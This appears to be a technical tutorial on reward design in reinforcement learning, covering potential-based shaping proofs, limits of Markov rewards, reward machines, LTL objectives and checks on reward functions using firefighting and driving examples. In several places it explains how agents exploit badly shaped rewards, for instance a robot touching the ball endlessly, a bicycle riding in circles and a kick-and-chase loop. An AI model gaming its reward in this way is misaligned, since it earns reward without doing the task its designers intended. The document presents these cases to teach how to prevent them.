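In Parr's version of the story, the designers add a reward for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could also happen, but Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation is that riding away from the goal was not penalized.

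The second well-known case is a robot footballer. The natural reward is for scoring, but an untrained robot rarely scores, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. In Parr's account, the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score. Suppose a touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 10. A robot that touches the ball five times a second earns the equivalent of a goal every 20 seconds, without risking a missed shot.

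One defence is to limit the total size of the intermediate rewards. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, bred a simulated football team by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the ones that perform best. They gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the other team's half, but scaled each kind of credit to its own decimal place. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths, kicking it in hundredths, goals in whole points and the match result in tens. Once a team could score goals, the small credits hardly mattered. Their team won one match, drew one and lost one at the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot football competition, and finished in the middle of the rankings.

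Designers can get much of the same protection by weighting rewards very unequally. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives scoring a weight of 1,000 and velocity towards the ball a weight of 0.05. A robot would have to approach the ball at a speed of 1 for 20,000 steps to earn as much as it would from one goal. In a match of ordinary length, endlessly approaching the ball therefore earns less than scoring, but the designer has to recheck the arithmetic whenever the weights or the run length change.

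### Paying for a change in potential

The more direct repair is to charge for each move away from the goal what a move towards it earns. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

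*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however good or bad the potentials are.

The result follows from adding up the extra rewards along one run. In a run of three steps through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, they are, after discounting:

- first step: γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)
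- second step: γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(*s*₃) − γ²Φ(*s*₂)

The first term on each line cancels the last term on the next. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends survive: γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀). For a run of *T* steps whose original return is *G*, the new return is

*G*′ = *G* + γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the middle term disappears. It also disappears in a run that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γ^*T* shrinks towards zero. That leaves

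*G*′ = *G* − Φ(*s*₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so the shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's return. The policy that had the highest expected return still has it. The differences in expected return between policies also stay the same, so a policy that was 2 points worse than the best is still 2 points worse.

For the bicycle on the track, the designer can set the potentials of the four positions to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential to 0. With γ = 1, a move to the right still earns −1 + 3 = 2. A move to the left now earns −1 − 3 = −4, and the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91.

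| Behaviour | No shaping | +3 for moving right | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One trip right and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| 100 trips, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −103 |

The agent no longer gains net reward by going back and forth, but it still gets an immediate reward for moving in the right direction. The same would be true of Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle if its potential were minus the distance to the goal, because the bicycle would lose all the reward it gained on each lap.

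The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Parr also summarises the converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show this for that task.

Syarubany and colleagues use a potential to help their humanoid keep its balance while kicking. The potential ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as the robot sinks towards the ground or as its capture point (the spot where it would have to put a foot to come to rest) moves away from the area under its feet. Their other weights trade stability against the quality of the kick, but they can give the potential a high weight without changing which policy is optimal.

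### Conditions that are easy to break

Suppose a robot stands one step from a goal worth 5, in a state with a potential of 9, and γ is 0.99. Moving carries no penalty, and the robot can stand still forever. In the original task, finishing is worth 5 and standing still is worth 0. With correct shaping, finishing gives a return of 5 − 9 = −4. Standing still gives 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09 per step, or −9 in total after discounting. Finishing is still better by 5.

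Parr notes that designers sometimes leave the discount factor γ out of the formula. Standing still then earns 9 − 9 = 0 at every step, while finishing earns −4 as before, so the robot's best choice is to stay where it is. Using a different γ from the task's causes the same kind of error because the terms no longer cancel.

**Ending a run with potential left over.** Suppose there is a ditch beside the robot, and driving into it ends the run with no reward. The ditch is as close to the goal as the robot is, so a designer might give it a potential of 9 too. Driving into the ditch then earns 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09, which is higher than the −4 for reaching the goal. If the ditch's potential is zero, driving into it earns −9 and the robot avoids it. The potential should therefore be zero wherever a run ends, whether in failure or success.

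The right potential at a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, reaching it ends the run, and the potential there should be zero. But often the training program cuts a run short just so it can start another, and estimates the rewards that would have followed. Setting the potential to zero at that point would penalize the robot for having been in a good position when time ran out. Syarubany and colleagues therefore set it to zero only when a run truly ends.

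**Rewarding the action itself.** If the designer adds 0.1 whenever the robot points its camera at the goal, the robot can stand still and point its camera at the goal forever, earning a total of 10, which is more than the goal is worth. A potential that depends on the action as well as the state does not solve this, because the telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(*s*₀, *a*₀), which depends on the agent's choice of first action *a*₀.

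Subgoal bonuses can break the pattern more subtly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), on reward functions written by language models, observes that an agent may change its route to collect even a one-time bonus. Suppose a direct route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and a route through a checkpoint returns 10 − 6 = 4. A bonus of 3 at the checkpoint raises the second route's return to 7. The designer can keep the original order by raising the potential by 3 once the agent has passed the checkpoint, so that the agent loses the 3 when the run ends. The state must then record whether the agent has passed the checkpoint.

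The real-robot footballer has a practical exception of this kind. Its distance terms reward getting closer and penalise getting further away, so the robot would normally be penalised for kicking the ball away from itself. The designers switch off that penalty while the ball is moving towards the goal. With a pure potential, the robot would only regain the lost reward by catching up with the ball, but without the penalty, running after the ball is a net gain. In principle, the robot could kick the ball forward, collect reward for running after it, dribble it back and start again, since the rewards for moving the ball forwards and backwards cancel out. The theorem no longer rules out this loop, although the penalty for each step makes it less attractive and a robot with limited practice may never discover it.

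### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the ranking of policies. The potential affects how quickly an agent finds the best one and how it behaves until then.

The ideal potential for a state is the return an optimal policy would get from there. On the bicycle track, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100. Moving right then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, moving left earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2, and the last move earns 100 − 100 = 0. An agent that compared only the rewards for its next action would ride straight to the goal, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

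If the designer reverses the potentials and uses 9, 6, 3 and 0, a move to the right earns −4 and a move to the left earns +2. Reaching the goal is still optimal, but an agent early in training will tend to go left, and may need much longer to discover the goal than it would have without the intermediate rewards. Less obvious mistakes have the same effect. A potential based on straight-line distance leads a robot to a glass wall in front of its target, and the robot has to lose reward before it can find the door.

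*Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives two examples of rougher estimates. In a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, the potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. If *n* is the number completed and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, the potential is

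Φ = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5

With *t* = 40 and two flags collected, the potential is −20. Collecting the third raises it to −12 if *t* stays the same.

Potential-based shaping can also fail to help in practice, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *RECREG* (2026), which studies how agents learn under safety rules, tested automatically generated potentials in a small grid world. One learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy. Another collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A different shaping method, based on cycles, improved results for both algorithms.

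According to Parr, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of future returns. This makes the method easier to reconcile with the advice of Sutton and Barto, who accept initial estimates as one place to put prior knowledge.

### Finding out whether a hint helps

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) distinguishes informativeness (speeding up learning) from two other aims, invariance (keeping the optimal policy) and interpretability. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise treats the classical theorem as a guarantee of safety. For shaping that changes during training, the review finds that the relationship between the speed of change and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

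Li and Shi measured the benefit of an informative reward for language models that write proofs in Lean. The result-only reward gives credit for a finished proof. The denser version also gives credit each time the proof checker confirms that a step has reduced the number of goals left to prove. They trained each configuration five times and averaged the number of training rounds needed to reach a 90% success rate, leaving out runs that broke down.

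| Model | Reward | Rounds to 90% | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Result only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 billion parameters | With progress credit | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | Result only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | With progress credit | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |

With the result-only reward, the model learned nothing in about 16 of the 40 training rounds because every attempt in a group had failed. This never happened with progress credit. A more cautious training algorithm kept the larger model from breaking down without the credit, but the model then needed 19.2 rounds. Final success was nearly the same in every configuration, so the credit mainly improved speed and reliability. Li and Shi's early single runs had suggested much larger gains, which disappeared when they repeated the experiment.

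The same idea failed for software repair, where they gave credit for the fraction of hidden tests that the model's code passed. Early in training no attempt passed any test, so the partial credit was no more informative than the final result. They recommend running the untrained model a few times first to see whether its attempts differ in partial progress. They also warn against rewarding tidy habits, such as writing well-formed proof steps, because a model that has mastered the task may then keep improving the habit at the expense of the task.

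Li and Shi call their credit a potential, but it does not follow the 1999 formula. A proof that splits one goal into two and closes both would earn two credits, while a direct proof would earn one, unless the rule also penalized the split. They justify the credit by arguing that it rises as the proof gets closer to completion.

### Working without a good potential

When nobody can write down a useful potential, a program may be able to learn one. Müller and Kudenko show pairs of images from a simulated robot task to a vision-language model, which judges which image is closer to a goal described in words. They then train a second model to give higher potentials to the preferred images. Wrong judgements may slow learning but don't change the optimal policy, so the vision-language model can be small and somewhat inaccurate. They report that the method still speeds up learning with such a model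 in two sets of robot manipulation tasks.

They also cap the potential at 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the last step earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With a potential of 1.5 just before the goal, the last step would earn −0.5. Finishing would still be optimal, but the agent would receive a negative reward every time it succeeded. Whenever the potential changes, they recalculate the extra rewards in the agent's stored experience so that it does not learn from a mixture of old and new values.

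Other designers accept the risk that intermediate rewards may change the optimal policy. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents to navigate websites, uses progress rewards that carry this risk and argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical when the true potentials are unknown. A designer can reduce the risk by phasing out the extra rewards during training, so that the agent finishes on the original reward.

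Knox recommends first writing a reward function without hints, then adding any hints, known as shaping, as a separate function. The designer can then plot the return from each function during training to see whether the agent is improving at the task or only earning more shaping reward. He and his colleagues examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards in detail. None of the papers described this separation, used a recognised safe shaping method, or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

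## Goals that a score per step cannot express

A designer who wants to add a harmless one-time bonus at a checkpoint needs a state that records whether the agent has passed it. Some goals, such as "report to the commander once, before entering", need a similar record for any reward to express them at all.

In a Markov decision process, the reward may depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. Suppose the state records only where the firefighter is standing. At the door, reporting earns *a* and leaves the firefighter there, while entering earns *b* and ends the run. Without discounting, a firefighter who reports *k* times and then enters gets *ka* + *b*. Each extra report therefore raises the return if *a* is positive, lowers it if *a* is negative and makes no difference if *a* is 0. No choice of *a* and *b* makes one report better than both none and two. Discounting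 doesn't help, because each extra report still always raises the return, always lowers it or never changes it.

A policy that depends only on the state has the same limitation, because its action probabilities at the doorway must be the same before and after the report. A firefighter who always reports there never enters. One who tosses a fair coin to choose between reporting and entering makes exactly one report in a quarter of runs, and no other probability does better.

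### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues studied how much this restriction limits a designer. They consider three forms in which a designer might know what the task is before choosing any reward:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all earn the same return and more than any other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also be incomplete

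A ranking can specify more than a goal does. For example, in a grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal quickly" does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

They prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Their proof uses an agent that must choose a different action in each of two states. For example, a guard passes a front door and then a back door, and should lock exactly one of them. Locking the front door earns *a* and leaving it open earns *b*. Locking the back door earns *c* and leaving it open earns *d*.

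| Run | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock only the front door | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Lock only the back door | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Lock both | *a* + *c* | No |
| Lock neither | *b* + *d* | No |

The returns of the two acceptable runs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable runs. The acceptable runs therefore cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Discounting shrinks *c* and *d* but does not change the argument.

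If the guard should lock at least one door, a reward of 1 per locked door nearly expresses the goal. It gives 2 for locking both, 1 for locking only one and 0 for locking neither, so every acceptable run scores higher than the unacceptable one. But the guard will always lock both, even though one is enough. No reward function can give the three acceptable runs the same total without giving the fourth that total too.

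A reward is easier to write when the designer wants one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that giving +1 for the action this policy would choose and −1 for any other always works. But the designer would have to know the right action in every state, and would then have little need for training.

### Deciding whether a reward exists

For a finite task that the designer can model completely, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It first calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later uses discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

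For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm continues as follows:

1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
3. Require every policy on the list to return at least ε less.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If ε is above zero, the rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward function does. The list in step 1 is sufficient because an agent can improve any bad policy one state at a time, and the last bad policy before it reaches an acceptable one must be on the list.

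The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If the designer allows only 0 and 1, ranking policies becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The answer also applies only to the environment the designer has modelled. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that suits both.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on small random environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike.

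### Any direction, as long as it is always the same

In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may move left, right, up or down, as long as it always moves in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short proof that no reward function makes exactly these four policies optimal.

For any reward function, each square has a set of best actions, and any policy that always picks from these sets is optimal from every square. If "always left" is optimal, left must be a best action in every square, and the same is true of right, up and down. If all four of these policies are optimal, every action is best everywhere, so zigzagging is optimal too. On a three-by-three grid, a designer who makes the four acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies optimal. Similarly, no Markov reward function can make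 playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

The proof assumes that the agent must behave correctly from every square. If every run instead starts in the middle of the grid and only the squares the agent visits matter, the designer can give 1 for any move from the start, 1 for moving right from squares directly to the right of the start, likewise for the other three directions, and 0 for everything else. Only straight runs earn the maximum, because the agent's position shows which way it went first.

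Abel and colleagues compare policies from a single start square. But they also count two policies as different if they differ only in what they do in squares the agent never reaches, even though every reward function gives both the same return from the start. Bowling and colleagues reject counterexamples of this kind because the two policies produce identical behaviour. The guard's two doors are a stronger counterexample because the runs differ.

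If runs can start anywhere, the position no longer shows what the first move was, so the state has to include it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to detect such cases. If it finds no reward function, the state may be missing information the task needs.

### A reward machine for the commander

The most complete memory would be the whole history of the run, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with each step. With five actions, ten steps allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences of actions, and an agent would rarely meet the same one twice. The designer needs to record only the parts of the history that affect the reward.

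*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) expresses such goals with a small automaton called a reward machine. The machine has a few states of its own and moves between them when a separate program, the labelling function, detects certain events, such as a report or an entry. In the simplest version, each transition gives a fixed reward.

The commander's instruction needs two working states and two final ones.

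| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reported | Neither | Not reported | 0 |
| Not reported | Report | Reported | 0 |
| Not reported | Enter | Failed | 0 |
| Reported | Neither | Reported | 0 |
| Reported | Report | Failed | 0 |
| Reported | Enter | Done | 1 |

A firefighter who reports and then enters gets a reward of 1. Entering immediately or reporting twice gives 0. The same step through the same doorway earns different rewards depending on what happened before.

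The agent must also observe the machine's state, or it still cannot tell the two situations at the door apart. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore combine each state of the task with each state of the machine. In the combined task, the reward is Markov again, so the designer can use any standard learning algorithm. Adding "not reported" and "reported" to the firefighter simulation would double its 400 states to 800, and the designer would also have to add actions for reporting and entering. In the more general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the brigade could use one score table before the report and another after it.

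Because the designer wrote the machine, a program can also calculate what reward a step would have received in any other machine state. Suppose the agent enters without reporting and gets 0. The program can add an imagined experience to the training data, in which the agent makes the same entry after a report and gets 1. The agent then learns the value of entering after a report before it has ever done so. Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with these added experiences, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

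A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. It can enforce "exactly one report" or "at most five", but not "as many reports as doors opened" in a building of unknown size. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends reward machines with counters. Alechina and Logan explain in *Lecture 2* that a machine with two unlimited counters can represent anything a computer can calculate.

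The machine also depends on its event detector. If the detector misses the radio call, the machine ends up in "failed" even though the firefighter followed the instruction. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses reward machines in settings where such errors can occur.

### Compiling a formula into a machine

Drawing a machine by hand becomes tedious when several instructions apply at once. A designer can instead write the goal in a formal language and have a program build the machine, as Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, proposed. LTL is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

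- **F** *p*: *p* is true at some step
- **G** *p*: *p* is true at every step
- **X** *p*: *p* is true at the next step
- *p* **U** *q*: *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and *q* does become true

If *r* stands for a report and *e* for an entry, the commander's instruction is

(¬*r* ∧ ¬*e*) **U** (*r* ∧ **X**(¬*r* **U** *e*))

In words, neither event happens until the firefighter reports, and from the next step the firefighter doesn't report again until entering. Formulas are easy to get wrong too. If the designer leaves out the first ¬*r*, the formula accepts a run with two reports, because the first "until" can skip the first report and end at the second. The English instruction also doesn't settle whether the firefighter may report again from inside, which this formula allows.

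Alechina and Logan describe how to convert a formula into rewards for runs that end. A program turns the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states for the same event, converts that into an automaton with exactly one next state for each event, and then adds rewards. *Skill Machines* (2022) gives a reward of 1 for a transition that completes the task and 0 for every other transition. Without discounting, the expected return is then the probability of satisfying the formula.

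Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of −∞ for a violation. This works if the agent can avoid violations entirely. But if every policy carries some risk of one, every expected return is −∞, and a careful policy scores no better than a reckless one.

The main drawback is that the number of machine states can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If it grows as 2^(2^*n*), there are 256 states at *n* = 3, 65,536 at *n* = 4 and about 4.3 billion at *n* = 5, all multiplied by the number of states in the task. More states also require more training. One term in the upper bound that *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) derives grows with the square of the machine's size. However, *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence that the explosion tends not to happen in practice, and the commander's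 formula needs only four states.

Goals without an end are harder because the agent never reaches a step at which it has succeeded. A patrol robot, for example, may have to keep returning to its station forever. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines are less expressive than LTL for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gets around the problem by having the agent maximise the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. To build the reward machine, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

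### Testing the whole trajectory

Another approach is to judge the whole trajectory and let a program work out the rewards for each step. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Wu and Ke ask the designer for two kinds of test: pass-fail tests, which check whether a trajectory meets a requirement, and indicative tests, which measure something about it, such as average speed. For a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, the requirements are an upright torso (the cosine of its angle must be at least 0.9), a torso height above 1.2 and a speed of 8.

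The tests become a training signal in four steps:

1. A program compares pairs of trajectories. If both pass every test, they tie. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins. If the numbers are equal, the program compares the results test by test, starting with the one that past trajectories have passed least often. If that doesn't settle it, the indicative tests decide, starting with the measure that most needs improvement.
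2. A neural network learns to turn the indicative results into a return for each trajectory, so that winners get higher returns than losers.
3. A second network learns a reward for each state and action, so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to its return.
4. A standard algorithm trains the agent on these rewards, and the cycle repeats with new trajectories.

Yu and colleagues tested this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks with carefully handcrafted rewards. They built their tests from the same quantities as those rewards and ran each algorithm ten times. The test-driven agents learned more slowly at first but ended up performing as well as or better than agents trained on the handcrafted rewards. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, the results were comparable on several tasks and clearly worse on others.

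The running task shows what the tests can add. Its handcrafted reward is

(3 × *stand* + *upright*)/4 × (5 × *move* + 1)/6

where the three scores measure height, posture and speed. *Stand* has three times the weight of *upright*, yet the agent trained on this reward stayed upright but did not keep its torso high enough. The formula allows such a trade. With *upright* at 1, an agent that lets *stand* fall from 1 to 0.9 comes out ahead if *move* rises from 0.5 to more than about 0.56. The test-driven agent ran equally fast and met both the height and posture requirements, though its height, posture and speed varied more from step to step. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for such variation. According to the extended version, *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025), neither agent reached the target speed.

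The designer no longer chooses weights, but still has to choose thresholds and how many tests to write for each requirement. A requirement split into three tests counts three times in the first comparison.

The method does not remove the Markov restriction either, because step 3 produces an ordinary reward for each state and action. A designer can easily write a test for whether the guard locked exactly one door. But suppose the two runs that lock exactly one door should return 1, the two that lock neither or both should return 0, and all four are equally common in the training data. The rewards that fit these returns with the smallest squared error give every run a return of 0.5. The guard learns nothing about which runs are acceptable unless the state also records what happened at the front door.

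### When one reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can represent. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. The preferences must meet five conditions:

- For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Preferences never run in a circle.
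- If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the step but not on what follows it.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. With the fifth, they are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward function to exist. The factor in the fifth condition acts as the discount factor and can vary from step to step, so an algorithm with a single fixed γ covers only some of the goals that meet the conditions.

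The commander's instruction fails the fifth condition. Suppose following it is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 0. "Report, enter" is then worth 1 more than "enter". Adding another report to the start of each gives "report, report, enter" and "report, enter". The first is now worth 1 less than the second, so the factor would have to be −1. If the designer's observations record whether the firefighter has already reported, the first and second reports count as different steps and can have different rewards.

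Memory can also help with some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, choosing the opposite is better, but the agent can do this only if the state records the first reward.

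Limits on average cost violate the third condition, and giving the agent memory does not fix this. With the cost limit of 2 from the earlier example, policy B (a reward of 4 at no cost) is better than policy A (a reward of 10 at a cost of 5) because A exceeds the limit. Now suppose the agent does nothing in 60% of runs, for no reward and no cost, and follows one of the two policies in the other 40%. The mixture with A has an average reward of 4 at an average cost of 2, which is allowed, while the mixture with B has an average reward of only 1.6. The mixture with A is therefore better, even though B is better than A on its own.

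A strict order of values violates the fourth condition. If no gain in property can justify any risk to life, then no gamble with a chance of death is exactly as good as losing some furniture. In a finite task, a large enough weight on the higher value may still produce the right policy, as in ethical embedding, but the reward will rank some gambles differently than the designer would.

The first condition excludes goals that the designer cannot compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends keeping this restriction in mind and being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, and a small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. If one of two rescue plans becomes a minute faster, an officer who was indifferent between them will choose it, but an officer who could not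 compare them may still have no preference, and no pair of numbers can represent that.

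## Checking a reward function against whole trajectories

Most people can tell which of two runs went better long before they can defend a score such as +0.8 for containing a fire. A designer can use such judgements to test a reward function before training anything. Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows of for finding a fault. It has four steps:

1. Write down a handful of trajectories from the same starting state. Include a good run, a bad one, a few in between, and one in which the agent does nothing.
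2. Rank them by judgement, before doing any sums.
3. Add up the rewards along each trajectory.
4. Compare the two orders. If a pair comes out the wrong way round, either a reward is wrong or the judgement is.

Knox applies the test to pairs of trajectories that everyone affected would rank the same way. In his example, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing, a total of +3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. Adding up these five rewards is enough to show that the reward function is wrong, because it gives the higher total to the crash, which nobody would choose.

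### Five ways to fight the same fire

The table shows five runs under the December 2025 rules of Osman and colleagues, without discounting. Each run starts in the firefighter's default state, with a moderate fire, four people inside and nothing prepared.

| Run | Actions in order | Professionalism | Proximity | Firefighter at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Update, prepare, contain, contain, evacuate four | 7.1 | 3.8 | Perfect health |
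| Mixed | Update, prepare, contain, suppress, evacuate four | 6.9 | 4.1 | Perfect health |
| Suppress | Update, prepare, suppress, evacuate four | 6.1 | 3.9 | Slightly injured |
| Early rescue | Contain, evacuate two, update, prepare, suppress, evacuate two | 6.3 | 4.1 | Moderately injured |
| Rush | Evacuate two | 1.0 | 2.0 | Incapacitated, two people still inside |

For Contain, professionalism totals 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 4 = 7.1 and proximity totals −0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 4 = 3.8. The totals for Early rescue and Rush fill the gap in the evacuation scores by subtracting 0.2 for each level of fire and 0.1 for poor knowledge, so an unprepared rescue scores 0.7 in a low fire and 0.5 in a moderate one.

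Rush belongs at the bottom of any sensible ranking, and it does come last on both values. The trouble is among the other four.

Professionalism and proximity were supposed to conflict here, since the first rewards preparation and the second rewards going straight in. The totals show little conflict because prepared plans score higher even on proximity alone. Without both preparations, the firefighter collapses by the third rescue. With four people inside, the best unprepared plan earns 3.4, the same as with three, but leaves the fourth person behind.

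No plan earns more than 7.1 for professionalism or 4.1 for proximity. Contain and Mixed reach those totals, and they differ only in the action that puts out the fire. A trainee who has to choose between the two values gains either 0.2 points of professionalism or 0.3 of proximity.

Discounting brings the conflict back. Rush earns 1 + γ for proximity, and its two rescues come first, while in Mixed nobody leaves the building until the fifth action. With γ = 0.7, the value Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used for a similar fire, Rush earns 1.7 and Mixed about 0.31. Rush stays ahead of Mixed for any discount factor below about 0.88. The dilemma therefore depends on the discount factor, which isn't in the score table, so a fire officer who reviewed only the table would miss the dilemma.

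### Longer runs earn more

Every action earns a score, so Mixed beats Suppress on both values simply by containing the fire first, even on proximity, which is meant to reward speed. Suppressing a moderate fire injures the firefighter, which is a good reason to prefer Mixed, but the scores don't account for injuries.

Early rescue includes the same extra action, and it scores higher than Suppress on professionalism, 6.3 to 6.1, even though its firefighter went in twice without preparing and came out moderately injured. A brigade that puts firefighter safety first would surely rank Suppress higher.

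The same feature makes it misleading to compare trainees who faced different fires. If the fire starts severe, a firefighter who updates, prepares, contains four times and evacuates everyone scores 8.7 and 4.2 on the two values, higher on each than any run that starts with a moderate fire.

Dividing each total by the number of actions doesn't help, because Rush then has the highest average proximity, 1.0. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every step works only if the penalty is within a narrow range. A penalty above 0.2 puts Suppress ahead of Mixed on proximity. Above about 0.23, an unprepared firefighter does better still by containing the fire once and rescuing three people, although the third rescue incapacitates the firefighter.

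Undiscounted totals also don't depend on the order of actions. Early rescue gets two people out by the third action, but it has the same eight actions as Mixed, so both earn 4.1 for proximity.

### A sign error in a printed formula

For their February 2026 version of the fire, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the professionalism of a rescue, as printed, as

1 − 0.2 × FI − 0.1 × KN

where FI is the fire intensity and KN is 1 when knowledge is good. This is the same reversed sign as in *Bridging the Gap*.

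One pair of trajectories is enough to show the reversal. Two firefighters each contain the fire twice, prepare the equipment, update their knowledge and rescue four people. One updates before the first rescue and the other after the last. The February rules allow the late update because a run continues after everyone is out.

| When the firefighter updates | Professionalism, as printed | Professionalism, as defined |
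|---|---|---|
| Before the first rescue | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| After the last rescue | 7.1 | 6.7 |

Anyone comparing these runs would rank the firefighter who looked first above the one who looked when the building was empty, but the printed formula ranks them the other way around.

There is a second mismatch at the bottom of the scale, where a rescue in a severe fire with poor knowledge should score 0. If a severe fire counts as 4, the printed formula gives 0.2, and correcting the sign would only lower it to 0.1.

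The error did not necessarily harm the February experiments, which tested whether an algorithm could recover a given reward function from comparisons between runs. An algorithm can do that even if the function is wrong. The error would matter to a brigade that copied the formula into a training simulator.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Ranking trajectories is one of eight checks that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied to the 19 driving papers they reviewed. They examined ten of the papers in detail, and for nine of those they had to ask the authors exactly what the task was. Failing any of the first five checks shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

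| Check | What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no argument that they are safe | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Wrong order | A pair of trajectories that people and the rewards rank differently | 7 of 9 reward functions gave a crash more than staying parked |
| 3. Wrong appetite for risk | A higher accepted crash rate than people would tolerate | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
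| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that earns extra reward | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
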